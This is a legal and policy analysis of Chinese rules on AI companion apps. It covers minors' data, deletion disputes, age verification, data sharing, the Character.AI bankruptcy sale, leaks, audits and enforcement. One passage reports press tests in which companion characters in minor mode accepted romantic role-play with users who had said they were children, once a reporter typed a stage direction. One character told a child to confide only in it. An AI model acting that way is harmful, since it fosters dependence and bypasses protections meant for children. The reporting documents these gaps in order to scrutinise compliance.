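The ban on virtual partners and relatives for under-18s protects privacy earlier than consent or deletion does, by preventing conversations that a provider could misuse. It could keep a lot of intimate data from being collected. A product manager for Glow, an earlier companion app from MiniMax, said that 80 percent of its users had suggestive or sexually explicit conversations with their characters, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). That figure covers users of all ages, and Glow left several app stores in 2023, so it is only a rough guide to what teenagers write today.

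The ban limits the roles a character may play with children but doesn't restrict what they may tell it. Southern Metropolis Daily found in July that MoMood offers users under 18 a choice of English practice or emotional support. A 15-year-old who talks to the support character about cutting herself gives the provider health information, even though the character isn't playing a romantic partner.

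The minor modes were also easy to get around. The day before the Measures took effect, the same newspaper published a test of ten apps, *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (2026). In Maoxiang's minor mode, a character agreed to be the father of the reporter, who was posing as a child, and told the reporter to confide only in him from then on. Several other apps refused a romance at first, then accepted it once the reporter typed a stage direction saying the two had grown close. The user had already said they were a minor, but none of these apps later stopped the story on that basis.

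Under the ban, providers must also decide what to do with minors' old conversations. Beijing Daily reported in *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026) that after one young user registered as under 18, the characters she had long talked to disappeared from her profile. It didn't say what happened to the chats. If they were with a virtual partner, the provider can no longer lawfully continue that service for her, so PIPL Article 47 probably requires it to delete them. The provider should let her copy them first.

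### When a parent wants the chats deleted and the child refuses

Geopolitechs criticised the draft's clause on deletion by guardians, asking what a provider should do if a 15-year-old firmly objected to a parent's request. It accepted that parents often need to intervene, but argued that minors also have personality rights and should have a say over their own data.

The agencies dropped the clause, but the conflict remains because Article 72 of the Minors Protection Law, as revised in 2020, already required companies to delete a minor's personal information promptly if the minor or a parent asked. Neither has to give a reason, and the rule applies until the child turns 18. Under the State Council's 2024 regulations on protecting minors online, providers must also offer a convenient way to delete the information, may not set unreasonable conditions, and must explain any refusal in writing.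 A provider that breaks Article 72 can face a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to ten times its illegal gains if those reach 1 million yuan.

Geopolitechs therefore criticised the draft for a power that parents already had. But Geopolitechs is still right that nobody has told providers how to handle the dispute. The table shows how the general laws divide control between parent and child.

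| | Under 14 | 14 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Who consents to data handling | Parent | Teenager |
| Which conversations are sensitive | All | Those with sensitive content |
| Who gives separate consent to training | Parent, for every conversation | Teenager, for sensitive conversations |
| Who can withdraw consent | Parent | Teenager |
| Who can demand deletion | Child or parent | Teenager or parent |
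| When a parent may read the chats | If the child is under 8, or in an emergency | In an emergency |

Parents of children under 14 have more control because they can withdraw the consent that the data handling depends on. The CAC's 2019 provisions on children's personal information, which cover only this age group, require providers to delete a child's data when a guardian withdraws consent or the family closes the account. A parent of a 15-year-old can have last year's chats deleted but can't withdraw the teenager's own consent, so the provider may still collect a new conversation the next day. To prevent that, the parent would have to use the controls in minor mode, which must include a way to block particular characters.

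The last row of the table comes from Article 63 of the Minors Protection Law, which forbids anyone to read a minor's letters, diaries, emails or other online communications. It makes exceptions for criminal and national security investigations, for emergencies that threaten the minor's safety, and for parents of children without legal capacity (those under 8 in Chinese civil law). The article doesn't mention chats with an AI, but they resemble both a diary and a message. The 2024 regulations let guardians request a copy of a minor's data, which would allow a parent to read the chats. But the Minors Protection Law ranks higher than the regulations, so a provider has good grounds to refuse a parent a transcript of a 15-year-old's conversations. The Measures are consistent with this, because they entitle guardians to safety alerts and an overview of the child's use, but not to the text of the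 chats.

Article 63 also forbids the "unlawful" deletion of a minor's communications. This probably doesn't help the teenager, because Article 72 makes deletion at a parent's request lawful. Article 19 requires parents to listen to the child and consider her real wishes before making a decision that affects her rights, but it gives the provider no role in checking that they did. The legal scholar Zhu Kui criticised this kind of gap in *儿童信息保护监护人替代同意制度的检视与优化* (2022), arguing that the law lacks checks on guardians' power to consent and neglects the child's own will. Zhu was writing mainly about parents who make money from videos of their children.

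In the 15-year-old's case, a provider could first confirm that the person asking is her guardian, without revealing anything she wrote. It could then tell her about the request and freeze the history for a few days, so that it can't be used by the companion or for training. During the freeze, it could offer her a copy of the chats and offer the parent the option to block the character. If the parent mainly objects to a company holding the chats, deleting them after she has saved a copy solves the problem. If the parent wants the attachment to end, blocking the character does more than deleting the chats. Her copy may have to leave out explicit role-play, because the Minors Protection Law forbids anyone to copy or possess pornographic material about minors.

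If the parent still insists, the provider probably has to delete the child's conversations. Article 72 makes no exception for a child who objects, although a court might find one in the law's general principle that decisions should serve the minor's best interests.

A clearer exception applies when the chats suggest that someone is harming the child. Under Article 38 of the 2024 regulations, a provider that learns this from a minor's private information must save the records and report to the police. Other laws and administrative regulations take precedence over Article 72, so a father who beats his daughter can't use it to erase what she told her AI companion. But the provider must give him written reasons for refusing, and a truthful explanation could put her in danger. It would be safer for the provider to cite only a legal duty to keep records, and to ask the police before sending him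 any more detail.

### Steps for a developer

**Providers need age groups that match the law.** The legal thresholds are 14 and 18. Zhumengdao sorts minors into those aged 8 or under, 9 to 15, and 16 to 18, according to Beijing Daily. These groups may suit its time limits, but the middle one includes both 13-year-olds, who need a parent's consent, and 15-year-olds, who can give their own. A provider needs at least the groups "under 14", "14 to 17" and "adult", and a date for moving each user to the next group.

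The provider has to switch the account to minor mode, which means removing characters that act as partners or relatives and making reality reminders, time limits and parental controls available. Article 14 also requires an appeals channel, since some of the switched accounts will belong to adults.

For a child under 14, a provider should ask the parent for consent and keep a record. The 2019 provisions require an option to refuse and a notice covering such matters as the purpose, storage period, security measures and how to have data deleted. The provider needs to ask about training separately. Under the 2024 regulations, it can't deny the child the basic service because a parent refuses non-essential uses of the data. Article 16 of the Measures refers to the user's consent, so a cautious provider would ask the child about training too. The record should show the wording of the request, the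 answer, the date, how the provider contacted the parent, and any later withdrawal.

The Measures don't explain how to check that the adult is the child's parent. Xingye requests a guardian's details, which may identify a real adult, but an older cousin could supply them. A household register would be better proof of the relationship, but it would also give the company information about the rest of the family. *分场景监护人同意规则检视下未成年人信息保护的困境与破局* (2024), an article in a Chinese information science journal, lists unreliable proof of age and consent among the main weaknesses of the current system. It also criticises the use of a single age cutoff for children who mature at different rates.

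Providers should keep minors' chats out of training sets. For users aged 14 to 17, they could separate sensitive chats from ordinary ones, but excluding all minors' accounts is simpler and avoids many mistakes. The exclusion must also cover past conversations. If a provider discovers that a user it treated as an adult is 13, it has to remove her earlier conversations from any dataset awaiting use and check which models were already trained on them. When a child turns 14, the provider should ask for her own consent to new training rather than assume that her parent's earlier consent covers it.

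### Age checks collect data about everyone

A provider can't identify the children among its users without checking the adults too. Article 14 lets the provider choose how to do this, and each method has different drawbacks.

| Method | What the provider collects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User states an age | An age or date of birth | Children can lie |
| Real-name check | Name and identity number | Children can use a parent's details |
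| Analysis of chats | An age estimate for every user | It misses children and flags adults |
| Face check | A facial image or template | It collects biometric data, which is sensitive |

In its July test of ten apps, Southern Metropolis Daily found only two that verified identity as part of screening for minors. Talkmaker asked new users whether they were 18 and required a name and identity number from those who said yes, so adults gave up more information than children did. Zhumengdao scanned the conversation and demanded a real-name check when the reporter wrote "I'm a 12-year-old student". Most of the others needed only a phone number and a verification code. Pengpeng worked without an account, which helps an adult's privacy but may leave the company unable to find a child's chats when a parent asks for their deletion.

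Maoxiang also checks users' messages for signs that they are minors. Beijing Daily reported that one user received a warning about minors after mentioning growing taller and being 170 centimetres tall, but could close it and keep chatting. The app had analysed an intimate conversation and flagged the user as a possible child without giving them any more protection. The industry commentator Zhang Shule suggested to the newspaper that platforms also look for accounts used mainly after school and during holidays, and occasionally require face recognition for doubtful ones. This would identify more children, but it would also subject teachers and university students to face checks because they have similar schedules.

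Software that identifies minors can also wrongly flag many adults. Suppose an app has a million users, 5 percent of whom are minors, and its software recognises 90 percent of the minors but wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. It would find 45,000 minors, miss 5,000 and flag 47,500 adults. If everyone flagged had to show an identity card, more than half of them would be adults.

The provider can reduce this by matching the evidence it requires to the decision. Weak evidence is enough to leave a user's chats out of training, because doing so requires no identity check and a mistake does the user no harm. The provider should have stronger evidence before it demands a document or removes someone's companion. After a check, it can keep the age group, date and method and delete the identity number or facial image, unless another law requires it to keep them. The PIPL supports this because it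 limits collection to the minimum needed and storage to the shortest necessary period (*Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021).

The 2019 provisions don't apply to automatically stored data that a provider can't identify as a child's. A provider might therefore prefer not to know which users are children, since this once reduced its duties. The Measures make that position hard to defend, because they require companion providers to look for minors and to cover the age structure of their users in safety assessments.

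Even a strict age check can misclassify a child's chats as an adult's. 羊城派's *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026) describes a ninth-grader who had used one companion app for two years and nine months. She had three adult accounts and one minor account. The adult accounts mostly offered her romances and had no time limit, while the minor account offered friendships. If the provider relies on the registered ages, it will treat her most intimate conversations as an adult's and may train its models on them.

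### Yearly audits

Under Article 37 of the 2024 regulations, providers must promptly report the results of their yearly audit of minors' data to the CAC or other authorities. Providers may do the audit themselves or hire a specialist, and the regulations don't require them to publish the results. The regulations also don't list a fine for skipping the audit, so a regulator would have to rely on the PIPL's general penalties.

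The audit covers compliance with all laws and administrative regulations on minors' data, which limit staff access more strictly than the Measures do for adults' chats. Under Article 36 of the regulations, an employee must get a manager's approval to see a minor's personal information, and the provider must record the access. This applies both to an annotator rating a companion's replies to a 16-year-old and to an engineer looking for a fault.

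An audit limited to registered minors would examine only one of the ninth-grader's four accounts. The auditor should also sample adult accounts that the provider's software has flagged as possibly belonging to children, and check whether their conversations went into training sets. Opening those chats would expose them to another reader, so the auditor should start with the age flags and dataset records and read the chats only where these conflict.

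## Passing conversations to other companies

A provider may run a companion's model on another company's servers and use a contractor's annotators to rate its replies, so a single message can reach several companies. Article 16 of the Measures forbids providers from giving users' interaction data to a third party unless a law provides otherwise or the rights holder explicitly agrees.

Unlike the training clause, this rule covers all interaction data. If a user complains about her boss, the provider can probably train its own model on the complaint unless she opts out, but it can't give the complaint to another company for training unless she clearly agrees. This favours large companies that build their own models, because a small app can't trade its users' chats for access to another company's model without their consent.

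The legal exception is also narrower for sharing than for training. The training clause allows exceptions under "laws or administrative regulations", but in City-Yuwa's translation the sharing clause allows them only under laws, so a State Council regulation can't authorise sharing by itself. gmt8press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), a rough English summary of the official announcement, leaves both exceptions out of its headline, which makes the rule look like a complete ban.

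The duty to contact a guardian or emergency contact in a crisis doesn't fit this exception neatly, because it comes from the Measures, which aren't a law. The legal basis is probably the PIPL, which lets a company handle personal information without consent in an emergency to protect someone's life, health or property. The provider should still disclose as little as it can, for example by telling the gambler's sister that her brother is in trouble without sending her the transcript.

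The clause also refers to the "rights holder", not the user. A user who agrees to share her chats may not be able to consent for a sister whose schizophrenia she has described in them.

### Which recipients count as third parties

The Measures don't define "third party", so providers have to rely on the PIPL, which has separate rules for three situations. Article 21 covers a contractor that handles data on the provider's instructions. Article 22 covers transfers caused by a merger, division, dissolution or bankruptcy. Article 23 covers giving data to another organisation that decides for itself how to use it.

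| Recipient | Third-party provision under the Measures? | Main PIPL rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host that only stores the chats | Probably not | Article 21 |
| Outside model supplier that only generates replies | Probably not | Article 21 |
| The same supplier, training its own models on the chats | Yes | Article 23 |
| Annotation contractor working to instructions | Probably not | Article 21 |
| Another company in the same group, for its own app | Yes | Article 23 |
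| Data buyer | Yes | Article 23 |
| Company that takes over the service in a merger or bankruptcy | Yes, but the PIPL probably permits it | Article 22 |

The "probably not" answers rest on the wording. The PIPL distinguishes "entrusting" data to a contractor from "providing" it to another handler, and Article 16 of the Measures uses the word for providing. "Third party" could be read more broadly to include contractors, but the agencies are unlikely to have meant that, because a provider would then need each user's explicit consent just to rent a server.

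PIPL Article 21 still requires a contract that sets the purpose, duration and method of processing, the kinds of data and the security measures. The provider must supervise the contractor. The contractor can't subcontract the work without the provider's permission, and it must return or delete the data when the contract ends.

Model suppliers are the hardest case in practice. A supplier receives the whole prompt, including any memory notes. If its standard terms let it use prompts to improve its own models, it is no longer just following the provider's instructions. The provider then has to obtain separate consent from users, after telling them the supplier's name and contact details, the purpose and method of the processing, and the kinds of data involved. A companion developer should therefore check that the supplier's contract bans training on prompts and sets a date by which the supplier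 deletes them.

An annotation contractor likewise acts on the provider's instructions when its workers rank replies, but not if it keeps the conversation excerpts and sells them to another client.

The clause on third-party provision also covers transfers between separate companies in the same group. When ByteDance steered Doubao users to Maoxiang, transferring their chats would have counted as third-party provision if different legal entities ran the two apps. If one entity ran both, the clause wouldn't apply, but using the chats for a new purpose could still require new consent under PIPL Article 14.

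A provider most clearly needs consent when it sells conversations to a data buyer, because the buyer wants them for its own purposes. The provider needs that consent from every user whose chats it sells, though truly anonymised chats may be an exception.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the US company that operates Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It sought to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets. Jones (2026) reported in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that these included its models, training datasets and users' private conversations.

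Two days later, 40 attorneys general (from 39 states and the District of Columbia) filed a notice with the court. Many accounts call it an objection. It was milder than that, because the states set out their concerns and reserved the right to challenge a sale later, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The lawyer You Yunting lists the nine conditions they proposed in 虎嗅网's *AI陪聊公司Character破产，用户私密聊天记录能拍卖吗？* (2026). Three concern the sale of data directly:

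- The company should disclose any sale of data and let users opt out.
- Users should be able to see and delete their data before the sale.
- Nobody should train AI on private chats without valid consent.

Under US bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids passing personal information to outsiders can sell that information only in line with the policy, or after an independent consumer privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise the court. Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer. The policy has a clause, quoted by You, about disclosing information during negotiations over a sale of the company's assets. But the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) points out that the company also told users in the policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

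The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the privacy policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the office also noted that when users asked, the chatbot said it wouldn't share their conversations without explicit permission. The chatbot's answer doesn't set the company's policy, but a user is much more likely to have read that answer than the policy.

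At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon let the sale process continue. He encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), which cites MLex. You's article ends there, but by 18 November the court had ordered the appointment and the US Trustee had chosen the privacy expert Lucy Thompson, according to Nguyen's announcement for Oregon's Department of Justice, *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

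The first bid for the platform was $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. The deal depended on a court order moving the chats without further consent from users, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

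In late November, 42 attorneys general formally challenged the terms. They counted more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Character.AI has only about 12 million monthly users worldwide, so many of these accounts must be dormant. Each chat came with the user's profile and internet address, and a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. The states objected that the buyer wouldn't have to honour deletion requests and could resell the data. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that Character.AI had stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025. This hadn't removed the old conversations.

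Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. The new owner would keep the platform running, and chats would transfer with it so that users could keep their characters and histories. The sale would exclude the accounts and data of under-18s. Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. As of 5 December, the court had not approved either deal, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

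The company's distinction is fair, because a companion without its history is worth much less to the person who talks to it. But a buyer that runs the platform can also train new models on the chats. The company announced that the buyer was committed to maintaining its privacy standards. Whether a court can hold the buyer to that commitment depends on the contract and the sale order.

The sale of the DNA-testing company 23andMe is the closest precedent. Several states agreed not to oppose the sale after obtaining safeguards, including a permanent right to delete genetic data, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The company had resisted asking its roughly 13 million customers for further consent, calling it impractical. The court approved the transfer, and the sale closed in July 2025.

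### The same sale under Chinese law

If Character.AI were a Chinese provider with users in mainland China, an auction of its chats for AI training would be very unlikely, in You's view. He reads the exception for laws in Article 16 as generally meaning requests from government bodies and courts. Without such a request, a seller would need each user's explicit consent, and a line in an old privacy policy wouldn't count as that.

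That argument is persuasive for a data buyer but less so for a company that takes over the service. PIPL Article 22 specifically covers bankruptcy. It requires the seller to tell users the recipient's name and contact details, and it requires new consent only if the recipient changes the purpose or method of processing. The PIPL is a law, so Article 22 can reasonably count as a law that "provides otherwise". You's argument relies on this consent rule because he assumes that the buyer wants the chats for training, but the winning bidder says it plans to keep the platform running.

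The table applies this reading to the terms reported in the US case.

| Issue | Character.AI sale | Hypothetical sale in China |
|---|---|---|
| Moving adults' chats | A court order would replace further consent | Notice is probably enough if the service continues unchanged |
| Deletion requests | According to the states in November, the buyer had no duty to honour them | The buyer takes over the duty |
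| Training for a new purpose | According to the states, the deal set no limit | New consent |
| Minors' chats | Left out of the sale | No automatic exclusion, but stricter consent and deletion rules |
| Buyer's identity | Backer named after the judge intervened | Name and contact details, but not necessarily the backer |

The second row would matter most to users. Under PIPL Article 22, the recipient must continue to perform the original company's duties, so users would keep their deletion right after a sale. The last row shows a weakness in the Chinese rule. A notice that named only a shell company set up for the purchase would meet the wording of Article 22 but tell users almost nothing about who would hold their chats.

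Article 22 also does not cover the bidding stage, when several companies may want to inspect the assets but only one will become the recipient. Showing real conversations to the other bidders would be ordinary provision of data to third parties. The seller could instead give bidders the number of users, message counts and invented sample chats.

If the buyer were abroad, the PIPL's rules on exporting personal information would also apply, and they generally require separate consent when the company relies on consent to handle the data. Trained models' weights aren't chat records, so the sharing clause probably doesn't cover their sale unless someone can extract conversations from them. Jones wanted the US court to pause the sale of both data and models until it knew how the company had built them. A Chinese buyer would have a similar reason to ask how a model was built, because one trained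 on sensitive chats without consent could expose the buyer to a legal dispute.

When another company takes over a provider, notifying users is a better rule than requiring their consent, provided that they have time to act. If the seller needed everyone's consent, users who missed the message would lose their companions. But a user who left three years ago will probably miss the notice too, and her chats would pass to a company she doesn't know. A provider should delete long-dormant histories before a sale and give all other users a few weeks to copy or delete theirs. Neither the PIPL nor the Measures sets such a period.

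### Leaks and the security duties

Conversations can also reach outsiders without being sold. In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found an unprotected server behind Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two companion apps from a Hong Kong developer. It exposed about 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from over 400,000 users. The server relayed data between parts of the system, and anyone who knew its address could connect and read the stream. The data didn't include names, but it included IP addresses and device identifiers, which could help someone match the chats to people.

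Bondu, a US company that sells a talking AI toy, exposed children's conversations in a similar way. Wired reported in January 2026 that two security researchers had opened the company's web console with an ordinary Google account and found about 50,000 chat transcripts. The console checked that visitors had an account, but not whether they were allowed to see the chats. Bondu fixed the flaw quickly after the researchers reported it.

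Article 16 of the Measures requires encryption and access control but sets no technical standard for either. The two failures show why a provider needs both. Disk encryption protects the chats if someone steals the disk, but a running server without access control will decrypt them for anyone who connects.

Companion app providers can't easily use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a conversation read it, because the model has to process messages as readable text. The provider or its supplier therefore normally decrypts them. A provider can still encrypt messages in transit and in storage, and store the keys separately from the database. A cloud host that stores encrypted chats without the keys can't read them, which also makes it easier to argue that the host is only a contractor.

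Access control then determines who can see the readable text. A support worker who handles refunds needs the payment record, not the chat. An engineer tracing a fault might get access to one account for an hour, with the reason recorded. Annotators should see only short excerpts without account numbers, and the outside model supplier should get only the memory notes needed for the reply. The same limits should apply to logs and message brokers, which developers can easily overlook because users never see them.

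If chats leak, PIPL Article 57 requires the provider to act immediately and notify the authorities and the people affected. The provider can skip telling users if its measures effectively prevent harm, though the authorities can still order it to. A provider should use that exception sparingly for companion chats, because users can't undo the exposure of a confession the way they can replace a stolen card number.

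## Checking whether a provider complies

Most official checks on a companion provider start from documents the provider wrote about itself. A user can test how the app behaves, but only someone with access to the company's systems can find out which conversations went into a training set.

### The safety assessment

Article 22 of the Measures requires a provider to assess its own service and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office, the CAC's local counterpart, in five situations:

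- It launches a companion service or adds companion features to an existing one.
- New technology significantly changes the service.
- The service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.
- The service may endanger national security or the public interest.
- Regulators have specified some other reason.

Provincial and national regulators can also order an assessment. Latham & Watkins interprets the launch rule as requiring the report before the service opens. City-Yuwa's translation is less definite, but app stores must check for the assessment, so a new app effectively needs one.

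A small app that was already running in July may not need an assessment. If it has 60,000 monthly users and adds no features, nothing clearly triggers one, even though the app may hold thousands of people's intimate conversations.

Article 23 lists what the report must cover:

- security safeguards
- the handling of training data
- the response to users in extreme states
- the number of users, their ages and the time they spend
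- protection of minors and older people
- complaints
- repairs to major safety problems found earlier
- anything else that needs particular attention

Just Security points out that the reports have no separate category for emotional dependence. They also have none for consent, copying or deletion. A provider could write under "training data" that it removes names and guards against tampering, without saying how many users agreed to training. A more useful report would give the number of conversations in each training set, the share that the provider classed as sensitive, and the number of consents and withdrawals. Article 23 doesn't require these figures, and the Measures don't require providers to publish their reports.

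### Filing, yearly review and app stores

Article 26 requires providers to file their algorithms under the 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, whose filing duty covers only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers of these services have ten working days after launch to submit the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. They must then display their filing number with a link to the public entry, so users can confirm that a filing exists. The CAC checks the filed documents every year.

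Some companies may also need an outside ethics review under trial rules that took effect in March 2026. According to an overview by the law firm Han Kun (2026), experts must re-examine three kinds of high-risk AI work, including systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect people's emotions or health. It is unclear whether a chat app counts as one. A company can skip the expert review if it has already completed an algorithm filing that included an ethics review.

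Each year the provincial office reviews the assessment reports on paper and checks the facts. If a provider hasn't carried out a required assessment, the office must set a deadline for a new one, and may inspect the company on site if it thinks this necessary. A provider with a complete-looking report may therefore never get a visit under the Measures. But regulators investigating a data complaint have wider powers under PIPL Article 63, which lets them enter premises, copy records and examine equipment. Article 29 of the Measures also lets them summon the head of a company whose service poses a significant safety risk.

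App stores must check that a companion app has its assessment and filing, and must refuse, label, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. A store can easily confirm that an assessment report exists, but not that it is accurate. Removal is still a serious threat. In May 2026, regulators in Hangzhou had the companion app EchoMe taken down after an investigation by Southern Metropolis Daily, and it hadn't returned by 21 July.

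### Data audits and the draft rules for large handlers

The PIPL separately requires every company that handles personal information to audit itself regularly. Under a CAC rule in force since May 2025, a company with data on more than 10 million people must do this at least every two years. Smaller companies set their own interval. The most direct official way to examine a companion provider's training sets is an outside audit, which regulators can order if the company's handling of personal information poses serious risks or after a large leak.

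In 2026 the CAC also published draft rules for large-scale handlers of personal information. According to Caixin Global, the proposed measures include encryption, de-identification, access controls and anonymisation. Most of these would add little for companion providers, because Article 16 of the Measures already requires encryption and access control, and PIPL Article 51 already mentions de-identification. Anonymisation could matter more if the final rules required it at a particular stage, for example before engineers reuse old chats.

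The draft also encourages certification, which would give users an outside opinion on a company's practices. But a provider with poor records could choose not to apply for it. The draft isn't binding, and even if the CAC adopts it, many small companion apps will probably be outside its scope.

### Penalties

The Measures' own penalties apply only where existing laws and State Council regulations set none. The PIPL's are in its Article 66.

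| Source | When it applies | Fine on the company | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | A breach that no higher rule penalises | None at first | Warning, public criticism, order to correct, halt on new accounts |
| Measures | The provider refuses to correct it, or the case is serious | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Order to stop the service |
| Measures | The breach harms someone's life or health | 100,000 to 200,000 yuan | Order to stop the service |
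| PIPL | Unlawful handling of personal information | Up to 1 million yuan if the company refuses to correct it | Warning, confiscation of gains, suspension of the app |
| PIPL | A serious case | Up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover | Closure; fines of up to 1 million yuan for managers |

A provider that trains on users' health conversations without separate consent, or sells chats without consent, breaks the PIPL and faces the larger fines. A provider that skips its safety assessment would face only the penalties in the Measures.

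A missing delete button could fall under either the PIPL or the Measures. If a user has withdrawn consent and the provider keeps her chats, it breaks PIPL Article 47. If she still uses the app and only wants to delete last night's conversation, the PIPL may not require deletion, and the Measures' smaller fines would probably apply.

Those fines are trivial for a large app. Based on reported revenue, Xingye and Talkie earned 200,000 yuan about every ten and a half hours in the first three quarters of 2025. An order to stop the service would cost far more. Regulators have also used the higher range for data violations. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan under the PIPL and two other data laws.

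### Enforcement since July 2026

Regulators have concentrated on what companions say and who can use them. On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online, whose targets include AI characters that produce suggestive content, Southern Metropolis Daily reported. The campaign's second stage covers breaches of minors' privacy and the checks for entering and leaving minor mode. The commentator Tian Feng told the newspaper that Shanghai's regulator had removed 14,000 AI characters and other agents that broke the rules.

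In September the CAC reported on another campaign, against misuse of AI. Regulators had told Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Wenxin to check their own services and improve how they block content harmful to minors, according to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026). Regulators across the country had removed more than 5.61 million items. These figures don't cover how providers use conversations.

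Regulators have continued to enforce the general data laws. They publicly named more than 1,100 apps and software components for data violations in 2025, according to 新华社's *违规收集使用个人信息 去年超千款App等被通报* (2026). On 20 September 2026 the CAC, under its Communist Party name 中央网信办 (2026), named 30 more and gave them 15 working days to fix the problems. Eleven had no working way to close an account, the problem closest to a broken delete button. Nine described their data collection incompletely or inaccurately, six published no data rules, and four pressed users for unnecessary permissions. The examples in the notice include a land-measuring tool and a translator, but no companion apps.

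The closest case is in Hainan province, where the regulator named 20 apps at the end of September, mainly social and AI tools, for problems such as collecting too much data and not stating its purpose, Xinhua reported. Two of the names, 佳伴 ("good companion") and 女友请签收 (roughly "sign here for your girlfriend"), suggest companionship, but they could equally belong to dating apps. The regulator cited the PIPL and two other general laws, not the Measures. In June it had ordered 19 generative AI apps and WeChat mini-programs to make similar corrections, 刘 reported in *海南省网信办通报查处19款违法违规App、微信小程序* (2026).

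No penalty for training on companion chats without consent, or for failing to delete the chats, appears to have become public by 5 December 2026. Regulators may have acted privately, since they don't publish every summons or order. They may also have started with violations that are easier to detect, such as sexualised characters, which anyone with a phone can find, because training data is visible only inside the company.

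Press tests have the same bias. The Southern Metropolis Daily tests of consent settings came before the Measures took effect and covered general assistants. In tests in July, a Beijing Daily reporter called the number on Xingye's website for reporting harmful content and got a recording that the line was out of service, although Article 21 requires a working complaints channel. Beijing Daily also found that Xingye charged 350 diamonds, about 3.50 yuan, to unlock an "on this day" memory. If these memories repeat a user's own past chats, the company is charging users for content that Article 16 lets them copy.

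Just Security read the privacy policy that Maoxiang updated on 15 July. The policy said that the app "may" require age verification and that a user could trigger minor mode by stating that they were underage. Otherwise, the user or a guardian had to turn it on. Any training filter based on registered age would miss a child who does not disclose their age or use minor mode, like the ninth-grader with three adult accounts.

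### What a user can test

From her own phone, a user can check the consent screen, the default setting, the copy function and the effect of deletion. To test deletion, she can tell the companion a fact, delete the chat and then ask about it. This works best with an invented fact the companion couldn't guess, such as a random four-digit locker number.

1. She records every screen while she registers, and looks for a training switch before changing any settings.
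2. She refuses training and checks that the companion and its memory still work.
3. She mentions the locker number once. The next day she asks for it in a new chat. If the companion can't recall it, she needs to find a fact that it does remember, or the later steps will be meaningless.
4. She exports her history and looks for the number, the companion's replies and any memory notes.
5. She deletes every chat that contains the number, including the one in which she asked for it.
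6. A week later she asks again, in a new chat and on another device, without typing the number.
7. She asks the provider for a copy of everything it still holds about her.

The companion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the number, so one correct answer after deletion is very strong evidence that the deletion failed. Even with ten guesses, the chance is only about 1 in 1,000. Waiting a week gives the provider time to clear its search index and allows the test to catch summaries that a background job wrote after the deletion.

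A wrong answer proves much less, because the provider may still hold copies that the companion doesn't read. Step 7 can sometimes reveal these copies, since a careless provider might send her the deleted conversation. If the conversation isn't in what the provider sends, she has to trust that the provider sent everything.

A user can't tell from the app whether the provider has respected her refusal to let it train models on her data. Asking the companion doesn't help, because a language model can't reliably report what was in its training data and may produce a false answer.

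### What only an auditor can test

In the Fudan University interview, Xin Yanyan called for the principles behind the Measures to become "executable and auditable technical code". For training data, this mainly means that an auditor can trace a conversation from the chat log to the model and back.

An auditor can check consent by picking random excerpts from a training set and using each one's code to find the user's consent record. The consent must cover training and predate it. The auditor also searches the next training set for chats from users who recently refused or withdrew consent. If 300 random excerpts all have valid consent, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of all excerpts lack it, though in a set of 10 million that could still be nearly 100,000 excerpts.

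Random sampling is worse at finding sensitive chats that the provider's software classed as ordinary. In the earlier sorting example, the software missed 10,000 sensitive examples out of 10 million. They would make up about 0.1 percent of the "ordinary" pile, and a random sample of 300 from that pile would contain none of them about 72 percent of the time. The auditor should therefore concentrate on doubtful cases, such as chats that narrowly passed the filter or came from accounts with a self-harm flag.

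The audit also has to include contractors. Caixin Global warns that companies outsource data labelling through several layers of subcontractors and can lose control of personal information in the process. An annotator may still have an excerpt of a conversation after the provider has deleted its own copy.

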